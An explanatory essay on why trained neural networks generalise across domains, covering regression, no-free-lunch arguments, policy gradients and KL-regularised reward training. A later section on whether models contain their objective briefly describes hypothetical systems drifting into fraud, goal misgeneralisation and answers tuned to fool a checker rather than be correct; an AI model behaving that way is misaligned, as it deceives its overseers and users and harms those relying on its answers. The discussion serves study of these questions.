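# Why neural networks trained to maximise an objective generalise across domains

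## What it means for a trained model to generalise across domains

In machine learning, generalisation is a trained model's ability to do well on inputs it was not trained on. It ranges from recognising a cat in a new photograph to answering a legal question after training on mathematics. Neural networks generalise more than many experts once expected, and researchers still disagree about why. One account starts from the fact that training fits a function to examples, as a statistician fits a curve to points. The network's behaviour on new inputs must therefore follow from the examples and from how the fit fills in the gaps between them.

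### The vocabulary of training

A neural network is a mathematical function built in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable factors, adds adjustable terms and passes the results through a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and a large network has billions of them. Their values determine what the function does, such as recognise handwritten digits or continue English sentences.

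The objective is the number that training raises or lowers by changing the model's parameters. A language model takes the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its usual objective is likelihood, the probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Engineers mostly work with the negative logarithm of the likelihood, called the loss, which falls as the likelihood rises. If the model gave the right token a probability of 1/4, the loss on that token is ln 4, or about 1.39. At a probability of 1/2, the loss is about 0.69.

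Gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss. For each parameter, the training program uses calculus to find how quickly the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with new examples.

Suppose a company trains a language model in this way on a large, varied body of text. This first and largest stage, pretraining, produces a base model. Fine-tuning is any later training that starts from the base model's parameters and uses a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own attempts instead of imitating supplied text, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded attempts more probable. Engineers call the model a policy when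 they treat it as a rule that assigns probabilities to actions or answers. A user then asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit to pay for ordinary wear. The reinforcement learning stage never scored a legal answer, and pretraining scored only next-token predictions, some of them no doubt in legal documents. If the mathematics training has nonetheless made the model's legal answers better or worse, that change is called transfer.

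A model trained to maximise an objective does so only in the sense that training selected its parameters for scoring well. It need not contain the objective or pursue it. Zack M. Davis, in *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, compares such a model to a straight line fitted to points by least squares. The line contains no representation of squared error.

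### Three achievements with one name

*Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) sorts generalisation into six kinds by how far a model's use departs from its training. Three achievements matter for the model in the example, and each has its own measure.

The most modest is success on new examples from the training source: more mathematics problems from the pool that supplied the training problems. Write $f_\theta$ for the network with parameters $\theta$, $L$ for the loss and $P$ for the source of the examples. Training lowers the average loss on the $N$ examples at hand,

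$$\hat R(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(f_\theta(x_i),y_i),$$

while the engineer cares about the expected loss on a fresh draw from the source,

$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,L(f_\theta(x),y).$$

To estimate $R$, the engineer keeps some examples out of training and measures the error on those. A low training error $\hat R$ is little evidence of a low $R$ on its own. *NN Generalization*, an MIT lecture (Isola, 2024), gives the example of a filing cabinet that stores every training question with its answer. It makes no errors on the stored questions but cannot answer any others.

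It can be hard to tell whether two datasets come from the same source. Rohlfs ran twelve well-known image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on a newer test set that Recht and colleagues had assembled by following the original procedure. One of the best, ResNeXt-101, scored 95.5% on training images, 79.3% on the official validation images and 67.5% on the new ones. All twelve scored between 11.8 and 13.6 points lower on the new images than on the validation images. Rohlfs attributes this loss to overfitting to validation images that researchers had consulted for years. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, cite the same work by Recht and colleagues as evidence that popular test sets have suffered little overfitting. The networks kept roughly the same order on every set and lost nearly the same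 amount, so it seems more likely that the new photographs were slightly harder than that all twelve networks had overfitted. If so, a careful attempt to copy the source still produced a distribution shift, a difference between the source of the training examples and the source of those met in use.

A model can also succeed at a new task in a familiar domain. For example, a model rewarded in training for solving mathematics problems may be able to find the faulty step in a student's proof, even though a correct answer takes a different form. The natural measure of this ability is the zero-shot score, the share of such tasks that the model gets right with no examples of the new task and no further training.

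The legal question tests the model in a new domain, where both the subject matter and the form of a good answer differ from those of the mathematics. Researchers can use zero-shot scores here too, and they isolate the effect of one training stage by comparing scores before and after it. For example, *Donors and Recipients* (2025) reports how many percentage points a model's scores rise or fall on other combinations of task and language after it is fine-tuned on one task in one language.

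Another measure is the number of examples that earlier training saves. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained networks on English text, fine-tuned them on code in the programming language Python and measured the loss on held-out Python. They then asked how much additional Python a network of the same size would have needed, starting from random parameters, to reach the same loss. For a network of 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the answer was about a thousand times as much as it had been given. When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

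$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\,\alpha}\,N^{\beta},$$

where $D_T$ is the data saved, $D_F$ the fine-tuning data and $N$ now the number of parameters. For text to Python, $\alpha$ was 0.18 and $\beta$ was 0.38. The saving relative to the data in hand, $D_T/D_F$, therefore shrinks by a factor of about 6.6 ($10^{0.82}$) each time the fine-tuning data grow tenfold. A tenfold larger network raises it by a factor of about 2.4. With plenty of Python, the advantage could even reverse: small pretrained networks ended up worse than small networks trained on Python alone, a failure that Hernandez and colleagues call ossification.

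*Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same measure to estimate the value of data from other domains to a given one. Outside language, too, the advantage of pretraining can shrink as data from the new domain increases. In *CENTILE* (2026), the model reads event records from computer systems. With one day of data from a new domain, the pretrained version scored 22.8 on a measure of job delay, where lower is better, against 43.7 for a version trained from scratch. After seven days of data, the two were level. Pretraining does not always help. In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), more pretraining lowered the loss on every target dataset except the genome of a house cat.

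### Why a good held-out score says little about a new domain

The expected loss $R$ is an average over one source, $P$. Legal questions come from a different source, $Q$, and the definition of $R$ does not relate the average over $Q$ to the average over $P$. For example, two functions can agree on every mathematics problem and disagree on every legal question.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a small example. The inputs are the sixteen strings of four bits, and the correct label is the first bit. A learner sees the eight strings that begin with 0, all labelled 0, and adopts the simplest rule that fits, which is very likely "always answer 0". If two of those eight strings had been held back as a test, the rule would have labelled both correctly, but it is wrong on all eight strings that begin with 1. The error comes from how the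 training strings were selected, not from the learner's preference for simple rules. A learner shown a random half of the sixteen strings would very probably have found the right rule.

Real models show a milder version of this. In one experiment, *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction* (2026) trained language models, one domain at a time, to revise a conclusion when its support is withdrawn, then tested them on four domains. Gains were larger and more consistent in the domain the models were trained on. In other domains, gains depended on the model and on the pairing of training and test domains.

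Held-out scores are still some evidence of how a model will do on nearby sources. The ImageNet classifiers that did best on the old photographs also tended to do best on the new ones. But both sets of photographs were collected in the same way, which isn't true of data on mathematics and tenancy law.

### The regression view

Davis's essay gives one of the strongest statements of the regression view. On this view, training chooses parameters so that a function passes close to a set of input–output pairs. For a new input, the network returns whatever value the function takes there. More parameters allow a more intricate curve, but it is still a curve, and the way to predict what it will do is to look at the data. Davis does not rule out that a fitted function might implement something like an agent, since functions can be almost anything, but would not assume so by default.

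The view extends to training on rewards, and the essay's example is the 2013 work by Mnih and colleagues on Atari games. An older method kept a table of the expected future score for each action in each situation. In Pong, a situation includes the positions of the two paddles and the position and velocity of the ball. The exact combination almost never recurs, so a table is useless. Mnih and colleagues replaced the table with a network fitted to the scores, which gave similar values to similar situations, including ones the program had never met. AIhub's *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (2020) presents a more general version of the view, in which reinforcement learning searches simultaneously for good data and a policy that fits them.

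A model trained to play Pong can handle ball positions it has not seen because a ball one pixel higher requires nearly the same move. It is harder to explain how a model can answer a legal question about a disputed deposit, because it is unclear by what measure that question is close to a problem about integrals, or to anything else the model has seen. Regression fills gaps between similar inputs, so explaining generalisation across domains requires explaining what makes inputs from different domains similar.

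In *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, Boaz Barak grants that the code for training a network is nearly identical to the code for fitting a statistical model, but finds that the outcome looks more like a student learning a skill. In classical statistics, mixing data from two sources makes each harder to learn, but networks trained to predict parts of their own input tend to improve as the mixture grows more diverse, and what they learn is useful for tasks that nobody had in mind during training. Those who view training as regression can reply that these are facts about how large fitted models behave, and that training them is still regression. That seems right, but calling training regression, though correct, doesn't by itself predict whether a network will behave like a student. Defenders of this view still need to explain why, among all the functions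 that fit the text and the mathematics equally well, training arrives at one that also gives sensible answers about deposits.

### Counting the functions that fit

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) describes someone who wants to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N) from three yes/no features, namely temperature, colour and smell. These give eight possible bowls, written as three-bit strings, and $2^8 = 256$ ways to label them. The eater has tried six of the bowls and disliked them all. Only 110 and 111 remain untried, so four of the 256 labellings agree with everything seen so far.

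| True labels of 110 and 111 | Error if the guess is N, N | Error if the guess is N, T |
|---|---|---|
| N, N | 0 | 1/2 |
| N, T | 1/2 | 0 |
| T, N | 1/2 | 1 |
| T, T | 1 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The other two possible guesses also average 1/2. Six bad bowls in a row give no reason, by this count, to expect a seventh.

The argument holds for any number of bits. For any unseen input, every function that fits the data can be paired with another that differs from it only on that input, so any guess is right for exactly one of the two. Averaged over all the functions that fit, every learning method is therefore right half the time on unseen inputs, however many examples it has used. With more than two labels, the average error is higher. Lattimore and Hutter give it as $(|Y|-1)/|Y|$ for $|Y|$ labels, which is 3/4 on a multiple-choice law exam with four options. This is the no-free-lunch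 theorem, which David Wolpert and others established in the 1990s.

The obvious objection to the average is that giving all four functions equal weight assumes that the past carries no information about the future. Under that assumption, as Lattimore and Hutter remark, a sky that has been blue for a thousand years is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to accept the assumption and argue that Wolpert needs to give one. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems*, replies in effect that the equal weighting was only ever a tool, and that dropping it does not by itself give any method an advantage. Some functions may well be more likely than others, but a given method gains only if the more likely functions are the ones it favours.

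To illustrate Wolpert's point, suppose that, among worlds consistent with the six bad bowls, "N, N" has probability 0.7 and each of the other three labellings has probability 0.1. A learner who prefers to continue the pattern guesses N, N and has an expected error of 0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2. A learner who prefers to break the pattern guesses T, T and has an expected error of 0.8. Both fit the data perfectly and face the same probabilities, so the first has a lower expected error only because its preference better matches the world.

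The dispute over who must justify the weights is about whether anyone is entitled to trust induction. Explaining why networks succeed requires only the weaker result that Sterkenburg and Grünwald still accept: no method that works from data alone does well in every situation where some other method would. An explanation of generalisation therefore has to identify which of the functions that fit the data training tends to select, and what structure in the world matches that tendency.

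Goldblum and colleagues argue that real datasets are far more compressible than random ones, meaning that a short program can reproduce much of their content, and that neural networks tend to learn simple functions of that sort. To support this, they took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, arranged the columns as if they were pixels, and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks predicted well enough for the researchers to prove non-trivial limits on their error, even though the tables had no spatial structure. The same tendency towards simplicity can evidently suit many domains. But the researchers trained a new network on each table, whereas the language model in the example has to answer the legal question with parameters already fixed by training on text and mathematics. The structure that helps it must therefore be something those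 sources share with the law.

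## Training by gradient as regression

The regression view starts from the claim that each parameter update is a step in fitting a function to examples. This is exactly true of next-token prediction, but it needs qualifying for training on rewards, because the model generates those examples itself.

### From squared error to next-token prediction

Least squares picks the line, or any other function, with the smallest total squared error. It follows from an assumption about noise. Suppose each observed value is the function's output plus a random error, $y_i=f_\theta(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$, and the errors have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and fixed variance $\sigma^2$. The probability density of observing $y_i$ is then

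$$p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(y_i-f_\theta(x_i))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The negative logarithm, summed over $N$ examples, is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^N\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^N (y_i-f_\theta(x_i))^2+\frac N2\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

The last term does not contain $\theta$, and the factor $1/2\sigma^2$ does not move the minimum. The parameters that make the data most probable are therefore the ones with the least squared error. The argument holds for any form of $f_\theta$, so it covers networks as well as lines.

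Cho (2025) points out in the lecture notes *Machine Learning* that a weakness of this noise model is that it has only one peak. If the same input comes with the output 0 half the time and 10 the other half, the best prediction under this model is 5, which never occurs. Text has many such cases because most sentences can continue in several ways.

A language model avoids the problem by giving every possible next token its own probability. In Cho's notation, slightly simplified, the probability of token $v$ after the text $x$ is

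$$p_\theta(v\mid x)=\frac{\exp(u_v\cdot h_\theta(x)+c_v)}{\sum_w \exp(u_w\cdot h_\theta(x)+c_w)}.$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is a list of features, quantities that the network computes from its input and uses in later layers. Each token $v$ has its own weights $u_v$ and constant $c_v$. With $h_\theta$ held fixed, the model is a multinomial logistic regression, which a political scientist might use to predict from age, income and region which of five parties a voter will choose. The political scientist picks the features by hand, whereas in a network gradient descent adjusts the layers that compute $h_\theta$ along with the weights $u_v$.

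Both fits correct their parameters in the same way. Write $z_v=u_v\cdot h_\theta(x)+c_v$ for the score of token $v$. If the token that actually came next was $y$, the derivative of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_v}\big(-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big)=p_\theta(v\mid x)-\mathbf 1[v=y],$$

where the last term is 1 for the actual token and 0 for all others. Suppose the model gives "deposit" a probability of 0.5, "money" 0.3 and "keys" 0.2, and the next word is "deposit". The derivatives are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so a step downhill raises the score of "deposit" and lowers the other two. For squared error, the derivative with respect to the prediction is $(f_\theta(x)-y)/\sigma^2$. Each is a prediction minus an observation, and the chain rule of calculus turns it into a change in every parameter that contributed.

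If a context recurs often in the data, these errors cancel out only when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the continuations. But long contexts almost never recur, so the model's prediction for a question about a landlord and a deposit depends on the features $h_\theta$, and texts with similar features get similar predictions. This partly explains what makes a legal question "close" to anything in the training data. The relevant distance is between features, which training itself shapes.

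### Rewards as weights on examples

Reinforcement learning has no observed answer to compare with a prediction, only a reward $r(y)$ for an answer $y$ that the model samples from its policy $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. When a program checks the answers, engineers speak of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The objective is the expected reward,

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y).$$

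No computer could add up this sum over every possible answer. The way round this is an identity from calculus, $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which turns the gradient into an average over the policy's own samples:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this the likelihood ratio estimator. The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is exactly the gradient that ordinary training would use if $y$ were the supplied answer to $x$. The training program therefore samples an answer, treats it as though it were a correct label, and scales the step by the reward. If rewards are 1 for right and 0 for wrong, this amounts to supervised training on the model's own correct answers. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective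 of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, conclude that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning, except that the model generates the outputs. (This is Damek Davis, not Zack M. Davis.)

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-probability is a sum over tokens in which every token has the same weight. If a correct solution includes unnecessary steps, the update raises the probability of those steps too.

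In practice, training programs usually subtract a baseline $b(x)$ from the reward. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Subtracting a baseline $b(x)$ from the reward $r(y)$ changes how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. Cho derives the average reward for the question as a good choice of baseline. The difference $r(y)-b(x)$ is the advantage of the answer. Worse-than-average answers now have negative weights, and training moves the policy away from them. Ordinary regression has no examples with negative weights, so the analogy is a little strained here, although the expected step is the same.

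Older methods make the link with regression explicit. Reward-weighted regression samples from the current policy $\pi_k$ and fits the next one by weighted maximum likelihood:

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_k}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how sharply the weights favour high rewards. At $\beta=0.5$, an answer with reward 1 counts $e^2\approx7.4$ times as much as one with reward 0. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) replaced $r(y)$ in the exponent with $r(y)-V(x)$, where $V(x)$ is a second function fitted by least squares to predict the reward from $x$. The paper's policies controlled simulated bodies, including a humanoid that learned a spinning kick, so $x$ was a physical situation and $y$ was a movement.

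Subtracting $V(x)$ divides all the weights for a given situation by the same number, so it favours no movement over another. But it keeps situations where almost any movement earns a high reward from dominating the fit. Peng and colleagues report a large improvement from this one change.

How to weight hard questions against easy ones is still in dispute. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a model answers question $x$ correctly. Training on expected reward follows $\nabla p(x)$, while maximum likelihood follows $\nabla\log p(x)=\nabla p(x)/p(x)$. The division multiplies the gradient by 100 for a question that the model gets right once in a hundred tries, and by only 2 for one that it gets right half the time. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that likelihood is the principled objective and that expected reward is only its first-order approximation, the leading term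 of

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The paper proposes averaging the gradient over the successful samples instead of all samples, and this method outperformed standard methods in the paper's tests.

Davis and Recht had already shown that several popular algorithms perform gradient ascent on an increasing function of $p(x)$. For training on correct samples alone, the function is close to the logarithm. For GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same question, it is close to $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. A flexible enough policy has the same optimum under all of these functions, with probability 1 on correct answers, so Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of them to $p$ itself. But a real network uses the same parameters for every question and stops short of the optimum, so how the function weights the questions can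 affect what the network learns, and the tests of the likelihood method suggest that it does.

### A dataset that the policy writes

*A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* summarises the regression view as "the model is the dataset". For pretraining, the dataset is indeed a good place to look for an explanation of the model's behaviour. In reward training, however, the policy generates the dataset during training, and each update changes what it will generate next.

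Training cannot reward an answer that the model never produces. If the model answers correctly 1 time in 1,000 and the program draws 16 samples, the chance that at least one is correct is about 1.6%. Davis and Recht conclude that the base model must already succeed some of the time, unless an engineer supplies correct answers, and that no refinement of the policy gradient removes this requirement.

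The samples can, however, be better than the policy's first guesses if another process improves them. Zack Davis's essay describes AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero fits two functions to board positions, one that predicts move probabilities and one that predicts the likely result. A search through possible continuations uses both to find better moves than the first function would have picked alone. Training then fits the move probabilities to the search's choices, using the same logarithmic loss as a language model, and fits the predicted result to the actual one by squared error. Each fit is ordinary regression, but the targets improve because the search finds things the functions have not yet learned. Explaining such a system therefore requires knowing how it generated its data as well as how it fitted them.

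### How the base model settles what the reward leaves open

Reward training often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ favours answers that were improbable under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a single question, the objective is then

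$$\max_\pi\;\sum_y\pi(y)r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \sum_y\pi(y)=1.$$

This has an exact solution. Introduce a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0.$$

Solving for $\log\pi(y)$ gives $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Hence

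$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), which gives this proof, describes the result as the base policy tilted exponentially by the reward. Reward-weighted regression uses the same weights. One round of it, starting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with unlimited samples and a fully flexible policy, would produce exactly $\pi^*$.

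The link with curve fitting is closer still. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) rewrites the penalised objective as

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, so maximising the penalised reward means bringing the policy as close as possible to a fixed target distribution defined by the reward and the reference policy.

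Suppose a mathematics question has three possible answers. A is wrong and earns 0, while B and C reach the right result by different methods and earn 1 each. The base model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. At $\beta=0.5$, the unnormalised values are 0.70, $0.25e^2\approx1.85$ and $0.05e^2\approx0.37$. Dividing each by their sum, about 2.92, gives new probabilities of 0.24, 0.63 and 0.13.

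| Answer | Reward | Base model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.0001 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| C | 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

B stays five times as probable as C in every column. Their rewards are equal, so the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ cancels from the ratio and leaves $0.25/0.05$. Weakening the penalty makes the wrong answer less probable but doesn't change the ratio between the right ones. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, prove the general result and propose raising the rewards of good answers that the base model rarely gives. In the example, C would need an extra reward of $\beta\ln5$, or about $0.80$ at $\beta=0.5$, to become as probable as B.

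The no-free-lunch argument did not settle which function a method would choose among those that fit the data equally well. Here B and C earn the same reward, so the base model's probabilities determine which is favoured, and that may be the worse answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a checking program can accept two answers that are not equally correct. If B reaches the right number through a faulty argument and C through a sound one, the penalty still resists any shift from B towards C.

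The 5:1 ratio holds only at the optimum of the penalised objective. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent reward training drops the penalty. Without it, all policies that put their whole probability on B and C score equally, and the path of training determines which one is reached. With one adjustable score per answer, the expected gradient on each score is $\pi(y)(r(y)-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward, here 0.30. The gradient is −0.21 for A, +0.175 for B and +0.035 for C. B's gradient is five times C's only because the policy samples B five times as often, and so the ratio of B's probability to C's grows.

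Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove a version of this for GRPO. They also trained a small artificial policy with three correct outputs, whose probabilities they could read exactly. Nearly all the probability ended up on the correct output that was most likely at the start. When all outputs started equally likely, chance differences in sampling determined which one came to dominate. The base model therefore influences the choice among rewarded answers even without the penalty. The penalty preserves the base model's preference, which training without it tends to exaggerate.

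None of this explains transfer, because the formula for $\pi^*$ applies to each question separately. If a policy were a table with one row per question, training on mathematics would change the mathematics rows and leave the legal rows unchanged. Real models do change on questions that were not scored in training (later experiments measure how much), and they can do so only because the same parameters produce the answers to all questions. The objective sets a target only for the mathematics questions, so the effect on the legal answers depends on how the network computes its function.

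### Whether a trained model contains its objective

That last point is central to a dispute over Zack Davis's March 2024 essay "'Deep Learning' Is Function Approximation", which responds to a passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky argued that even intensive training on an exact loss function need not produce a system that represents the loss internally and keeps pursuing it in new conditions. His example was evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness, though humans don't explicitly pursue it. He concluded that many plans for making AI safe would fail.

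Davis agrees with the claim but, given the example of the fitted line, finds it odd that anyone would expect otherwise. The loss determines how the fitted line depends on the points. Davis also asks, "Mean squared error of what?", to show that a loss function implies nothing without its data.

Davis gives an example of how a fitted function could still cause harm. A system searches for actions and uses a fitted function to predict how much money each would add to a bank account. If the search finds that fraud adds money, the function will steer the system towards more fraud. The function would be generalising as expected, but from data that measured the wrong thing. Davis thinks it more likely that somebody will deliberately build an agent out of such parts than that one will form unnoticed inside a fitted function.

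Several replies to the essay accept that training is function approximation but deny that much follows from it. One commenter objects that the phrase leaves out how the function is computed. A good chess player needs to consider what the opponent might do next, so a search for parameters that play chess well may well find parameters that themselves carry out a search. Another commenter sees a fallacy in the word "just", because learning that a language model is "just next-token prediction" mostly teaches us how much next-token prediction can do. These replies seem right as a point of logic, since a function is defined by which outputs it pairs with which inputs, whatever the steps between them. But showing that a particular network contains a search takes evidence from inside the network, which the replies don't provide.

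Another reply is that the two sides mean different things by "loss". Davis means a general formula such as squared error, while Yudkowsky means the formula with the training data already filled in. In Yudkowsky's sense, it is reasonable to ask whether a model has captured the loss, because the data include many examples of what people wanted. A further point from the same discussion is that a model trained to the lowest possible loss would behave optimally on the training data, whatever went on inside it. In the decision-theory sense, where preferences are inferred from choices, the model would then have the objective as its goal, at least in the situations that training covered.

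The three-answer example shows how both sides can be right. Someone could store the optimal policy as three numbers, 0.24, 0.63 and 0.13, and nothing in that list computes a reward. Yet anyone who also has the base model's probabilities can recover the difference in reward between B and A from behaviour alone:

$$\beta\left(\log\frac{0.63}{0.25}-\log\frac{0.24}{0.70}\right)\approx 0.5\times(0.93+1.07)=1.$$

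The objective selected these three probabilities and left an exact trace in them, but a list of probabilities does not pursue an objective. A model pursues an objective only if some computation inside it estimates how well possible answers would score and favours the better ones. A program that predicted the checker's verdict on each answer and then sampled with the same three probabilities would do that. On this question, no behavioural test could distinguish the program from the list, and both would get the same training score.

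The list and the program would respond differently to a new question, such as the one about the tenant's deposit. The list has no entry for it, while the program would search for an answer it predicted a checker would accept, which may not be the legally correct one. A model that is optimal on the training data could respond in either of these ways or in many others, including goal misgeneralisation, where a capable model pursues the wrong aim in a new setting. Real training also stops at a low loss rather than the lowest possible one, so even the guarantee about the training data is approximate.

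## Why a flexible fit predicts new examples from the same source

The easiest test of a fitted function is a new example from the same source as its training data, and the regression view explains the most about this case. Yet for much of the past decade, many researchers thought neural networks violated the rules of regression even here, because networks with far more parameters than training examples still predicted new examples well.

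### Networks that can fit random labels

A curve flexible enough to pass through every data point will usually follow the errors in the data as well as the trend, so it will predict new points poorly. Statistical learning theory analyses this problem, called overfitting, in terms of capacity, which is roughly the number of examples that a class of functions can fit whatever their labels. If the capacity is finite and the sample is large enough, then with high probability every function in the class, including the one training picks, has nearly the same error on the training examples as on new ones. Capacity often grows with the number of parameters, but the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have infinite capacity with only one parameter, because a fast enough wave can fit any labels on arbitrarily many well-placed points.

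In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues measured how much standard image networks could fit. One of their datasets was CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. They replaced every training label with a random one, so the labels had no relation to the photographs. The networks still fitted the training labels perfectly, with the learning rate and other settings unchanged. When they corrupted only some of the labels, the error on new images rose with the share of corrupted labels towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes. With the true labels, the same networks fitted the training images and also did well on new ones.

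Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why we cannot attribute generalisation to gradient descent reaching only a small, low-capacity part of what the network could express. If the reachable functions had low capacity, training error and true error would be close for any labels. With random labels, the error on new images was 90%, so the training error should also have been near 90%, but it was near zero. The usual precautions against overfitting do not explain generalisation either. When Zhang and colleagues stopped altering the training images, penalising large parameters and randomly silencing units, networks trained on true labels became only slightly less accurate on new images.

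In 2019 Belkin and colleagues reported that, as a model grows, its error on new examples first falls and then rises, as textbooks had taught, but then surprisingly falls again. The error peaks near the size at which the model can just fit every training example, and beyond that size it sometimes falls below its earlier minimum. They called this pattern double descent and found it in neural networks, decision trees and ensembles of models. Physicists had described the same curve by 1989.

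### A polynomial that behaves the same way

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this behaviour is peculiar to neural networks. The main exhibit is a polynomial with a very large number of terms, $f(x,w)=\sum_{j=0}^{J}w_jx^j$, fitted by minimising

$$-\log p(y\mid f(x,w))+\sum_{j=0}^{J}\gamma^{\,j}w_j^2,\qquad \gamma>1.$$

The first term is the usual misfit between curve and data. The second penalises each coefficient more heavily than the one before it, so the fitted curve uses high powers of $x$ only where low powers fail to fit some of the data.

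Suppose a cubic must pass exactly through two data points, (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and the penalty only chooses among the cubics that do. The penalty sets the constant and squared terms to zero, leaving $w_1x+w_3x^3$ with $w_1+w_3=1$. If all coefficients are penalised equally, $w_1=w_3=1/2$ minimises the penalty, and the prediction at $x=0.5$ is 0.31. Under the graded penalty with $\gamma=10$, the minimum is at $w_3=1/101$, and the prediction is 0.50. If the points came from the line $y=x$, the graded penalty gives almost exactly the right answer. If they came from $y=x^3$, the right answer is 0.125 and the equal penalty comes closer. As with the bowls of oatmeal, the preference helps because it matches the source of the data.

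The penalty still allows the polynomial to fit noise. With powers up to 150, Wilson's polynomial followed both simple and complicated trends sensibly, and it also passed exactly through points that were pure noise. The curve uses low powers when they fit the data, and otherwise becomes as complicated as the data require. On three problems of varying difficulty, and with every amount of data tried, a smaller penalised polynomial of order 15 predicted at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of the same order.

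Wilson also reproduces the CIFAR-10 experiment with a Gaussian process, an older method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. The Gaussian process fitted the altered labels with no training error, and its accuracy on new images declined steadily as the share of altered labels grew. So a model can fit noise perfectly and still predict decently even when the method is undisputedly regression, although this combination had seemed to require a new theory.

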